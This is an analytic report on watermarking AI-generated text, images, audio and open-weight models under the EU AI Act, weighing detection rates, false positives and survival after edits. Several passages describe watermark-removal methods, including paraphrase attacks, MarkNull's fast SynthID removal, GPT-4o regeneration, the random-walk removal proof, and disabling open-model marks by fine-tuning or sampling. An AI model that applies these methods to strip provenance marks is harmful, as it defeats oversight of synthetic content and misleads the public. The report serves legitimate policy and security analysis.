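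Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, rejected the complaint about quality. Bontcheva told the news site Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

Anthropic said that it added no hidden characters or extra tokens, and people who examined the text character by character agreed. The surveillance claim is much harder to check. The published SynthID-Text method embeds no message, and Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key could identify a user. But a company could give each customer a different key and trace a passage by trying the keys in turn, and no outside test would reveal this. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove their case without an independent audit of the keys.

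### What Google and OpenAI do

Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products and has released reference code that anyone can run. It compared marked and unmarked replies across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Google ran this test itself and published only the totals. The result is reassuring but expected, because the test used the non-distorting setting, which is designed to preserve the quality of each individual reply.

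OpenAI, which never released its earlier text watermark, announced a new one, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. API customers anywhere can switch it on for selected models, but it is off by default outside the EU, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. OpenAI kept it off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", although its checking tools for images and audio are open to everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

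textGrain combines features of the green-list method with Aaronson's sampling. An "entropy budget" sets how much of the model's ordinary randomness it preserves, so that replies repeat themselves less. This has a price, and the title of a statistical analysis of the method states it plainly: *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026).

### How often detectors find the mark

After the EU duty began, Nemecek and colleagues independently tested SynthID-Text. Outsiders can't turn off Claude's watermark for comparison, so they applied Google's open code, in its non-distorting setting, to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it from the same random seed, and once without it from a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked runs showed how much ordinary answers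 differ. The models also attempted 364 programming problems, ten times each, under the same three conditions.

The watermark reduced quality very little. Perplexity changed by 0.3% on each model, less than the change from a new seed on Llama. Another language model compared marked and unmarked answers without labels and picked the marked one 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama. Ties were common, and no human judged the answers. On Gemma, 61.8% of the marked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the marked programs passed, against 63.8% of the unmarked ones, a small but measurable loss.

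Detection was much weaker. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages on both models, and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code it did little better than guessing. A randomly chosen marked program scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, and most were too short to provide much evidence.

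Nemecek and colleagues treat the failure on source code as a possible breach of the duty to make output detectable. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code from that duty, so a regulator who follows them would not count the failure as a breach. The result for prose matters more, because the Code requires a mark on text of 200 tokens or more, and at 200 tokens the open version of SynthID-Text misses three in five passages.

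OpenAI reports better results for textGrain. At the same 1% target, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but it did substantially worse on mathematics. The higher figures may reflect a better scheme, a better detector or an easier subject. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but did not publish figures for the comparison.

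### After rewording

OpenAI also measured how replacing words with synonyms affects detection. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입* that detection of 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were changed, and to 17% when 25% were changed. A person who rewrites a chatbot's essay to sound more like themselves could easily change one word in four.

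Paraphrasing and translation similarly weaken SynthID-Text. In WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, SynthID-Text's true-positive rate fell from 99.8% on untouched text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the rates for all ten watermarks in the benchmark below 30%. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites these figures alongside its own test.

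Tamim and Khan examined whether a watermark could serve as evidence in an American court, where judges ask about a method's known error rate. They generated 30 marked texts with each of three schemes: the green-list method, a variant called Unigram that keeps the same lists throughout, and an open version of SynthID-Text. They then had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, paraphrase the texts, and kept only rewrites that stayed close to the original meaning. The SynthID detector missed 24 of the 30 marked texts even before paraphrasing. Paraphrasing erased the mark in 58 of 59 rewrites of texts that the detector had caught. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 human-written control texts (5.4%), including a standard sentence from typing tests.

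The texts were only 50 tokens long, however, a quarter of the length at which the Code requires a mark. At that length, the green-list detector needed about 78% green tokens to reach its threshold of z = 4, so it was bound to miss many watermarked texts. The 59 rewrites also came from just six original texts. The study is good evidence against relying on a watermark in a short message, but weak evidence about a page of prose.

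The finding about paraphrase is better supported, because the larger benchmark had a similar result. None of the methods in that benchmark held up well when ChatGPT rewrote the text, which gives the Code's signatories a good argument that surviving a paraphrase is not yet "technically feasible".

### When the false-positive rate is wrong

All these detection rates assume that the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu et al., 2026) found that the true rate can be far higher, partly because many watermark tests guarantee only an average over all the keys a company might have drawn, while the company draws one key and uses it on everything. Suppose the detector never flags human writing with nine keys in ten, but flags 10% of it with the tenth. The average is 1%, but a company with the tenth key wrongly flags ten times as many texts as it advertises.

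Calibration causes the other problem. The trained SynthID detector has no formula for how often chance produces a given score, so its makers must set the threshold by running it on a sample of unmarked text. The threshold is valid only if the texts people check later resemble that sample. When the researchers ran the detector on Python code, its false positive rate exceeded the intended rate with every key. For textGrain, the average rate stayed near 1%, but the rate for some keys was well above that. Across all the text and image watermarks in the study, the highest rate exceeded 40%.

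Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter threshold for watermarks whose guarantee averages over keys. To keep the overall rate at 1%, a detector could require a result that chance would produce only once in 40,000 cases (0.5% × 0.5%). In the green-list example, where 60% of the tokens are green, the detector would then need about 410 tokens instead of about 135. This correction does not work for detectors that depend on calibration, such as SynthID's, and Dao and colleagues advise against using those where a false accusation would do serious harm.

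They rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and tested the SynthID detector that Google's publications suggest it uses. A careful company could test its own key on millions of human texts and replace it if it performed badly. But none of these companies has published its calibration, so the claim in Blopig's post that keyed detection would bring "essentially zero false accusations" for long Claude prose is premature.

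### Human writing that a model has edited

A correct detection can also mislead, because the watermark shows that a model was involved, not that it was the author. The watermark is stronger when the model chose more of the words. If Claude corrects only the commas in an essay, the essay carries almost no watermark. If Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the full watermark even though the ideas, argument and evidence are the writer's own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* pointed out in August that communications staff who have Claude tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI signature on it.

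Most real cases fall between these extremes, as when someone asks a model to tighten a draft. The green-list formula gives a rough idea of when such a text would trigger a detector. If 60% of the model's tokens and 50% of the writer's are green, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag a 200-token passage once the model had chosen about 82% of the tokens. The threshold falls to about 37% for a 1,000-token essay and 18% for a 4,000-token report. A long document can therefore trigger a detector after fairly modest editing, and the detector's confidence is a poor measure of how much of the document the model wrote. Real editing would follow these figures less neatly, because models have less freedom when they revise than when they write.

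A careless reading of such a result would do the most harm to people who write in a second language. Earlier research found that forensic classifiers wrongly flag their work more often because its vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector does not share that bias, because it checks for a key rather than judging style. But these writers are more likely to have a model translate or polish their work, which puts a real watermark into it. A journal or university that treats the mark as proof of ghostwriting would penalise them for help that its rules may allow.

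Nobody has published reliable error rates for text that mixes human and AI writing. If an institution makes a mistake, the writer has to dispute it using a detector that the model's provider built, calibrated and controls. Under a fair rule, the institution would treat a detection as a reason to ask how the writer used the model, and would look at drafts and version history before deciding.

### Why the open tests do not settle how Claude and Gemini perform

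Tests of open versions have given inconsistent results. SynthID-Text had a true-positive rate of 99.8% on clean text in one benchmark and 39% at 200 tokens in another study. The model, text length, watermark strength and type of detector can change the result. In WaterPark, the green-list method kept a true-positive rate of 85.8% on one model and 33.4% on another under the same attack.

Anthropic has not said how strongly it applies the watermark, whether it turns the watermark off where the model has few plausible next words, or how it sets its detector's threshold. Its detector may well outperform the simple average that Nemecek and colleagues used. But a more capable model's next word may be more predictable, which would leave less room for a pattern. The 39% figure is therefore a reason to doubt claims that detection is reliable at 200 tokens, but it is not an estimate of how often Anthropic's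 detector finds Claude's watermark.

Regulators and independent researchers could easily resolve some of this uncertainty. They are eligible for Anthropic's private preview, so they could generate a few thousand passages with Claude, paraphrase half of them, add some human writing, and count how many of Claude's passages the detector catches and how many human ones it wrongly flags. They would need only a yes-or-no answer for each passage. Testing the claim that the watermark does not harm Claude's writing would require Anthropic to release matched outputs with and without the watermark.

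## Images: how well invisible watermarks survive editing and removal

An image has much more room for a watermark than a page of text. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values, and a developer can shift nearly all of them slightly without anyone noticing, whereas a page of text offers a few hundred word choices. The EU's Code of Practice uses the image watermark as a backup for signed metadata, which a screenshot removes. Published detection rates for image watermarks range from almost 100% after everyday edits to almost zero after a determined attack.

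### Encoders and decoders

The most common design uses two neural networks trained together. The encoder makes tiny changes to a copy of a finished picture, and the decoder scores any picture on how strongly it shows those changes. In training, the developer penalises both networks when the decoder misses a marked picture or flags an unmarked one, and limits how far the marked copy may differ from the original. The training program also damages each picture at random, for example by cropping, recompressing or brightening it, before it reaches the decoder. The encoder therefore learns to put the signal where this damage does not destroy it.

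*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's image watermark, SynthID. The decoder first tests whether a mark is present. It can then read a payload, a string of bits that might identify the AI model or partner company that made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to other companies, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

Researchers often use bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that the decoder reads correctly, to measure how well these marks survive. Random guessing gets half the bits right, so a bit accuracy of 50% means the payload is lost. Even at 99% bit accuracy, a decoder whose errors are independent reads a whole 136-bit payload correctly only about 25% of the time (0.99¹³⁶), so developers usually store the information with some redundancy.

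A stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to see, and a longer payload makes a mark both harder to detect and easier to see. Gowal and colleagues tested visibility with human raters, who gave 10,000 ratings to 1,000 AI-made images and reported any flaws they noticed. Half the ratings were for marked versions. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any of its rivals. Two rival marks did well on the automatic quality scores that many papers rely on but badly with the human raters.

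Logos, black-and-white photographs and nearly uniform pictures are the hardest to mark invisibly, and Google can choose not to watermark some of them. This is probably lawful in the EU, because the AI Act takes account of the type of content. However, a regulator who tested a generator on plain logos could get a misleadingly poor result.

### Marks added during generation

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Developers can build a watermark into this process. One method retrains part of the generator so that every picture it produces carries the mark. Another leaves the generator unchanged and chooses starting noise that carries the mark. The Tree-Ring scheme, for example, hides a pattern of concentric rings in the noise. Its detector runs the generator backwards from the finished picture to estimate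 the starting noise, then looks for the rings.

Marks of this second kind shape the whole composition, so they survive many treatments that only disturb fine detail. Some cause no loss of quality, though restricting a generator to certain kinds of noise may make its pictures less varied. However, running the model backwards is slow, and each mark works only with its own model.

Google chose to watermark finished images rather than mark them during generation. It wanted one watermark for all its models, including future ones, and it expects detection to happen far more often than marking, because search engines and social networks might eventually check most of the images they handle. Watermarking finished images also lets Google mark the output of a competitor's model, which has since become important.

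### How far SynthID has spread

Google announced SynthID in August 2023 as a trial for some customers of its image generator Imagen. In its May 2025 post *SynthID Detector*, which launched a checking portal for journalists and other testers, Google reported more than 10 billion marked items. A year later, the total was over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

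That total is the number of marks Google applied, and it doesn't show how many survived or were ever checked by a detector. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times by the same date. Google did not introduce that check for images until November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Even if every check had been of a different marked item, people would have checked only one mark in 2,000 this way.

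OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images made with ChatGPT, its programming agent Codex or its API. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company also kept Content Credentials because the two methods fail in different ways. OpenAI also opened a public tool that checks for both. If neither is found, the result is inconclusive about whether OpenAI's tools made the image, which is appropriate because marks often disappear.

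Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page now lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow, and offers the SynthID Detector to everyone. Having one detector for several companies' output makes checking much easier and partly provides the interoperability that the Code requires by February 2027.

An attack that removes SynthID works on every partner's pictures. Google can improve its decoder at any time but cannot re-mark a picture that has already left its servers, so each of the 100 billion items depends on the version of the encoder that marked it. Gowal and colleagues warn that later versions may inherit a weakness from earlier ones. Opening the detector to the public also makes oracle attacks easier.

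Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance use their own watermarks and detectors. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, compared the tools that appeared over the summer and found other gaps. For example, OpenAI's checker did not accept video, so some journalists were uploading screenshots of video frames instead.

### Ordinary edits

The most detailed test of SynthID on everyday edits is Google's own. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O and seven published watermarks. They applied 30 common edits, each at a random strength and again at its most severe, and counted how often each detector found its mark at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares SynthID-O with three of the seven: WAM and VideoSeal, both from Meta's researchers, and StegaStamp, an older academic design.

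| Treatment | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 edits, random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 89% | 72% |
| Added noise | 99.98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Spatial changes, such as rotation | 99.98% | 84% | 68% | 25% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 96% | 85% | 50% |
| Several edits combined, most severe | 98.06% | 56% | 31% | 27% |

Noise barely affects any of these watermarks, but edits that move the pixels do much more damage. At the most severe settings, SynthID-O, WAM and VideoSeal do worst against combinations of edits. A picture that people repeatedly crop, caption and repost goes through such a combination.

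These results are impressive, but Google trained SynthID on a wide range of edits, chose the 30 used in the test and set the maximum severity of each, based on human judgements of whether the picture was still usable. The competing watermarks ran with the settings their developers released. SynthID-O is the version for partners, and Gowal and colleagues give no equivalent figures for the version used in Google's own products.

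There is much less independent evidence about SynthID. In one case, a fake image of US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread on Reddit and X, and the fact-checking site Snopes used SynthID to show that it was AI-made. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark had survived people taking and reposting screenshots. But EBU Spotlight found that the detector missed a Google-made image that someone had photographed on a screen. Under the Code, marks should survive being photographed this way too. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the mark survives.

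A detection tool can also fail when the watermark is intact. Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site, made a picture of a robot with Gemini and turned it into a short video, then photographed and filmed a real person. When asked to check these files for SynthID, Gemini could mix up the results within a single conversation, so anyone using it as a detector should open a new chat for each file.

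Meta launched its image generator Muse Image in July 2026 with an invisible watermark called Content Seal, and said the signal would remain when users "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" a picture, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*. That same week, two Reuters journalists, Vyas and Davis (2026), tested the watermark for *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. They generated 40 pictures with Muse Image, and Meta's detector verified every original. They then cropped each picture to between a third and a half of its size, and the detector failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

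A sample of 40 is small, so the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Even 40% is hard to reconcile with the promise. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Cropping to a third is severe but common, for example when someone cuts one face out of a group photograph or trims a wide picture to fit a phone screen.

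A detector can recognise every original and still miss many crops because cropping removes part of the signal. If the signal is spread evenly across the picture, cropping to a third of the area leaves a third of the evidence and divides the detector's test statistic by √3. A mark that scored z = 5 in the original would score 3.5 in a crop of half the area and 2.9 in a crop of one third. The threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% is about 3.1, so the detector would find the mark in the larger crop but miss it in the smaller one. A trained decoder will not follow this formula exactly, but it also loses evidence when a picture is cropped.

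Meta has signed the Code, which lists cropping among the typical operations that marks must withstand. The EU's marking duty applied to Muse Image only from 2 December because the product was on the market before August. The Code does not specify how much cropping is "typical", so a regulator who repeated the Reuters test now would have to decide whether a one-third crop qualifies. Google's results do not provide a benchmark because they combine cropping with other spatial changes.

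### Deliberate removal

Attackers have three main ways to remove an image watermark. Distortion attacks apply ordinary edits more strongly, and usually ruin the picture before they reliably remove a good mark. Regeneration attacks pass the picture through another generative model, which redraws it. Adversarial attacks calculate small changes that make the detector fail. Research published up to 2024 showed that regeneration could erase most of the watermarks then in use, though it often blurred the picture and lost detail. Marks hidden in the noise that generation starts from survived better, and for a while they seemed to solve the problem.

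UnMarker, an adversarial attack from 2025, needs no access to the detector, and its developers presented it as universal. *DeMark* (2026) reports that it takes up to five minutes per image and noticeably reduces quality. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured more than ten minutes. Both results come from researchers proposing competing attacks, who have some interest in an unflattering result.

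General-purpose image models can also remove watermarks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared UnMarker with two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Black Forest Labs' FLUX, on pictures generated from 100 prompts and carrying the Tree-Ring mark. GPT-4o removed the mark more effectively than plain UnMarker, although UnMarker changed the pictures less. When UnMarker also cropped 10% of the picture, the detector found the mark in only 18% of its output, against 56% for GPT-4o. A light crop, which casual users often make, therefore contributed a great deal to the strongest attack. The result also seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' statement that UnMarker does not work on marks in the starting noise.

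If someone repeated the GPT-4o experiment through ChatGPT today, OpenAI would add a SynthID watermark to the new picture, so it would still be marked. Running an image model on one's own computer avoids this problem.

The most damaging recent result is MarkNull, an attack that Cao and colleagues published in August 2026. It alters the compressed representation in which diffusion models work. The attacker needs only a public image model, with no knowledge of the watermark or access to the detector. In tests on nine watermarking schemes, covering marks added after generation, by a retrained generator or in the starting noise, average bit accuracy fell to 53.14%. With a 100-bit payload, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would need about 66 matching bits, but an average image would have about 53 after the attack.

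Cao and colleagues also report removing SynthID watermarks with a 100% success rate and no perceptible damage to the images. The original version of their attack takes five to ten seconds per image, and a faster version takes half a second. The same approach reduced detection of two video watermarks to about chance.

Gowal and colleagues did not claim that SynthID would withstand this attack. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they tested SynthID against weak regeneration models. Their main aim was to make attacks by people without inside access "computationally infeasible at scale". At half a second per image, one computer could process 100,000 images in about 14 hours. If other researchers confirm the result, Google has missed that aim for the attacked version.

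Removing a watermark may leave a detectable trace. Cao and colleagues built a detector for pictures that MarkNull had processed, and suggest it as a partial defence. It has the usual weaknesses of a forensic classifier and would need updating for each new attack. It could show that somebody had tampered with a picture, but not who had generated it.

We don't know how many people remove watermarks. Indicator noted in May 2026 that websites were already claiming to erase SynthID, and EBU Spotlight reported similar tools in the summer, but neither publication tested whether the tools worked. A free website that does what MarkNull does would matter more than the research itself, because it would let people with no skill remove watermarks as well as experts can.

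### Why no watermark is unremovable

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that new watermarks cannot solve the removal problem for good, even if they resist every attack known so far. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. It proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even when the key is secret and the attacker does not know which scheme is in use.

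The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. Zhang and colleagues write this as a function Q(x, y), which scores how well an output y responds to a prompt x. The attacker succeeds by turning a watermarked y into some y′ that the detector does not flag, with Q(x, y′) at least as high as Q(x, y). The new output can differ in meaning from the old one as long as it answers the prompt at least as well.

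The second is that the attacker can make small random changes, such as redrawing one small patch of a picture. Each change must have at least some minimum chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them must be able to turn any good output into any other.

The proof treats the attack as a random walk. The attacker starts from the watermarked picture, makes a random change, keeps it only if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. After enough steps the walk has "mixed", meaning that the current picture no longer depends on the starting one. The starting picture was the attacker's only connection to the secret key, so the final picture is independent of the key.

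A useful detector must rarely flag pictures produced independently of the key. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the walk ends at an unflagged picture 99% of the time. A watermark designer could block the attack by making the detector count most good pictures as watermarked, but it would then constantly flag innocent people's pictures.

If a prompt has exactly one correct answer, an attacker cannot change the output without reducing its quality. But the generator also has no choice of outputs in which to hide a watermark, so this exception does not help the watermark's designer.

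The assumption about mixing is more open to doubt. Nobody has shown that small edits can lead from any good picture for a typical prompt to any other, and a random walk stuck in one region might never remove the watermark. The quality judge may also make small errors that build up over hundreds of steps. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. In 2023 they could ask a chatbot to grade text but not pictures, and today's models can grade both.

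They also use a thought experiment to explain why better models help the attacker. Suppose a request has N good answers, and the user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition that only one answer in N is likely to meet. A model able to satisfy the condition would have essentially one answer to give, leaving no room for a watermark.

As a demonstration, Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks from the output of Meta's Llama 2, and the detectors' average z-scores fell from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6. They report that the same method removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality. Their theorem is a more lasting contribution than these tests, since the watermarking schemes are now old.

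The theorem bounds the number of steps by the mixing time, which nobody knows for real pictures, so removal could still take a lot of computation. If the walk needed 5,000 successful changes and one attempt in four succeeded, the attacker would have to generate and grade 20,000 pictures to clean one. MarkNull is fast because it exploits a feature that current watermarks share, and future watermarks might not have it. The theorem also doesn't imply that casual users will bother to remove watermarks. A fully mixed walk may end at a different picture, so it is more useful to a spammer who needs any attractive image than to a propagandist who needs one particular scene.

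Weak watermarks are still possible, and the Code's binding commitment on typical operations requires nothing stronger. A provider could fairly cite Zhang and colleagues to explain why an expert was able to remove its mark, but not to excuse a mark that disappears when someone crops a photograph.

### Measuring what survives

Even if nobody can promise that a watermark will survive everything, a provider can state what it survives and how often. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026), written with the EU's marking duty in mind, proposes that companies document how much statistical evidence remains after each kind of edit, at stated error rates and in a form that an auditor can check. The proposal was developed for text, but most of it also applies to images.

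Their calculation starts from ρ, the share of the signal that an edit leaves intact. The detector's evidence shrinks to ρ² of its original amount, because the detector cannot tell which parts of the text survived and averages the intact parts with the ruined ones. If an editor replaces 10% of the words in a text whose watermark depends on the previous four tokens, about 59% of the signal survives. The detector then needs 2.9 times as much text to detect the mark as reliably as before. If the evidence shrank only to ρ, it would need 1.7 times as much. In a small simulation, using ρ instead of ρ² overstated the amount of editing a watermark could tolerate by a factor of nearly two.

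The second part of the proposal changes how a detector reports its findings. Delbianco and colleagues set separate limits on reporting a watermark that is absent and ruling out one that is present. The detector then gives one of three verdicts: "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive".

Gowal and colleagues describe the same statistical method for SynthID. For example, the provider could keep 999 unmarked pictures and 999 marked ones, edited in ordinary ways, and record the detector's score for each. The picture being tested then gets two *p*-values. The first is the share of unmarked pictures that score at least as high as it does, and the second is the share of marked pictures that score at least as low. Each count includes the picture being tested.

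Suppose 4 unmarked pictures score as high as the questioned one, and 299 marked pictures score as low. The *p*-values are 5/1000, or 0.5%, and 300/1000, or 30%. If the limits are 1% for false attribution and 5% for false exclusion, the detector rejects "unmarked", keeps "marked" and reports that the evidence supports a watermark. After a heavy crop, the *p*-values might be 8% and 12%, so the detector could reject neither explanation and would report an inconclusive result. If Meta's tool worked this way, many of the 22 missed crops might have come back as inconclusive, which would mislead fewer people than a failure to verify.

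Under the proposal, the provider would publish a certificate before launch listing the kinds of content, lengths and edits it had tested. It would also issue a signed report with each detection and recalibrate as conditions change. A certificate for Content Seal might state that the detector finds 95% of marks in pictures cropped to two-thirds, and 45% in smaller crops. This would put figures on "heavily cropped" that a regulator could check by generating a few hundred pictures.

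This is a sensible way to fill the gap that the Code leaves, but it has two limitations. The error guarantees hold only when the item being checked resembles the calibration sample, and a picture that an attacker has deliberately altered does not. Delbianco and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim universal robustness. A certificate also does not set a minimum strength, so a company could honestly certify a weak watermark. The regulator would still need to decide what strength is acceptable, although it could at least compare certificates from different companies.

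Known survival rates also make it possible to estimate how many uploads originally carried a watermark. Susser and colleagues compare watermarks to testing wastewater for disease, which tracks an outbreak without diagnosing anyone. If a platform finds SynthID in 3% of its uploads, and tests show that 75% of the marks survive its processing, then about 4% of uploads originally carried one. A failure rate too high for judging a single picture causes little trouble in this kind of estimate, as long as someone has measured it. The estimate still omits AI-made pictures that never had the mark.

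### Audio

Sound, like images, is much easier to watermark than text. Google marks the music and speech its models produce, and OpenAI began adding SynthID to supported audio on 31 July 2026. An encoder can mark most of a recording while the generator is still producing it, but it can mark a picture only after the picture is finished. Google's detector also indicates which segments of a recording carry the mark, which helps when someone has inserted a few synthetic words into a genuine speech, a common kind of deception.

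The evidence on how well audio watermarks survive is weaker than for images. Gowal and colleagues describe the research on them as sparse, and their tests cover only images. Playing a recording aloud and recording it again is probably the most important treatment that the Code expects audio marks to withstand, because it takes two phones and no skill. Photographing a screen is the equivalent for images, and it stopped the detector from finding SynthID in the image that EBU Spotlight checked.

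## Open-weight models: marks the user can switch off

Google can watermark every Gemini picture because it makes the picture on its own computers and adds the mark before anyone else has the file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, and users run the model on machines they own or rent. Users choose the program that turns the model's output into words or pixels and decide whether to add a watermark, so they can generate an unmarked picture instead of having to remove a mark from one.

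### Marks outside the weights

Users could easily switch off the watermark in early releases of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The sample program that came with the weights called a separate watermarking library after the model had finished a picture, so anyone could remove that call or run the weights with a different program.

Marks in a diffusion model's starting noise have the same weakness. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that a user can start from ordinary random noise instead. The sampler adds the text watermarks in Gemini and Claude. Anyone who has a model's weights can avoid this kind of watermark by drawing from the model's word probabilities with an ordinary sampler, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*.

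### Marks in the weights

Developers can avoid this problem by building the mark into the weights, so that the model produces marked content whichever program runs it. For images, Meta's Stable Signature did this by retraining the decoder, the last stage of a diffusion model, which turns a compressed representation into a picture. Its inventors found that trying to remove the mark badly damaged the pictures. Hu and colleagues later reported that further training removed it from a version of Stable Diffusion while the pictures kept their quality. This kind of removal has to succeed only once, because every picture the altered model then makes is unmarked.

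Researchers have tested more of these methods on language models. One is distillation, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024. A developer trains a copy of the model to imitate the original with a watermark, such as the green list, switched on. The copy learns to prefer green tokens without a separate watermarking step, and the usual green-list detector still works.

GaussMark, published by Block and colleagues in 2025, adds a little random noise, ξ, to one group of weights and keeps the noise as the secret key. To check a text, the detector uses the original model to calculate a gradient, *g*, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely. If the text came from the marked model, the gradient tends to point the same way as the noise. With σ as the standard deviation of the noise, the test statistic is

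ψ = ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ / (σ‖*g*‖)

For text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so it has the same thresholds as the green-list z. Dao and colleagues' warning about companies that use a single key also applies here.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes the third method, which adds a secret random number to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then slightly prefers the same tokens in every context, and the detector adds up the secret numbers for the tokens in a text.

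### How long the marks last

Users routinely modify open models, usually for reasons unrelated to watermarks. They quantize a model (store its weights less precisely) to fit it on a cheaper machine, merge it with another by blending their weights, or fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark durable if detectors can still find it after such changes.

The researchers put each kind of mark into Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, modified the model and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens for each modification. The table shows how many passages the detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

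| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

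Quantization barely weakens the mark because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour close to the original, and the mark is part of that behaviour. Fine-tuning on general text weakens it most. With 100 passages per test, the middle figures could be off by about 10 percentage points, but the drop from 99% to 35% is far too large to be chance.

The way the test blended the two models explains the merging result for the method from Christ and colleagues. The test blended them along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps sin 45°, or about 71%, of each secret number at the halfway point. At a setting of 0.9, where the unmarked model supplies most of the blend, only sin 9°, or about 16%, remains and detection falls to 35%.

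Fine-tuning on mathematics damaged the mark less partly because the test passages were news articles. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a mark fades fastest in the subject the user trains the model on. A company that fine-tunes a model to write legal letters may therefore lose the mark in legal letters first.

### What the unremovability proof assumes

Christ and colleagues describe their watermark as unremovable, but their proof assumes that an adversary changes only the added numbers. They argue that anyone who could remove the mark by altering other weights could use the altered model to learn how to remove it through the added numbers, but they leave a formal version to future work.

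They also tested the mark on two models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. In responses of about 300 tokens, the mark persisted unless the adversary made changes large enough to noticeably reduce quality. In the tests on Llama 2, however, fine-tuning on web text, which the proof does not cover, cut detection to 24% without making the text less fluent. Median perplexity was 7.5 before fine-tuning and 7.1 afterwards.

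Gloaguen and colleagues also make the more basic objection that no prominent open model has a component for storing these added numbers, so the developer has to build one in, and a user can disable it. The proof is serious theory, but the word "unremovable" would mislead a regulator who didn't know the proof's assumption.

### Newer attempts

The most direct way to make a mark last longer is to train it in more thoroughly. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens, where the usual recipe uses 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found the mark in 81% of passages at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 48% for the usual recipe and 91% for a model trained from scratch with the mark. After fine-tuning on web text, though, detection rates for the three versions were between 47% and 63%,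 and the extra training would be expensive for a large model.

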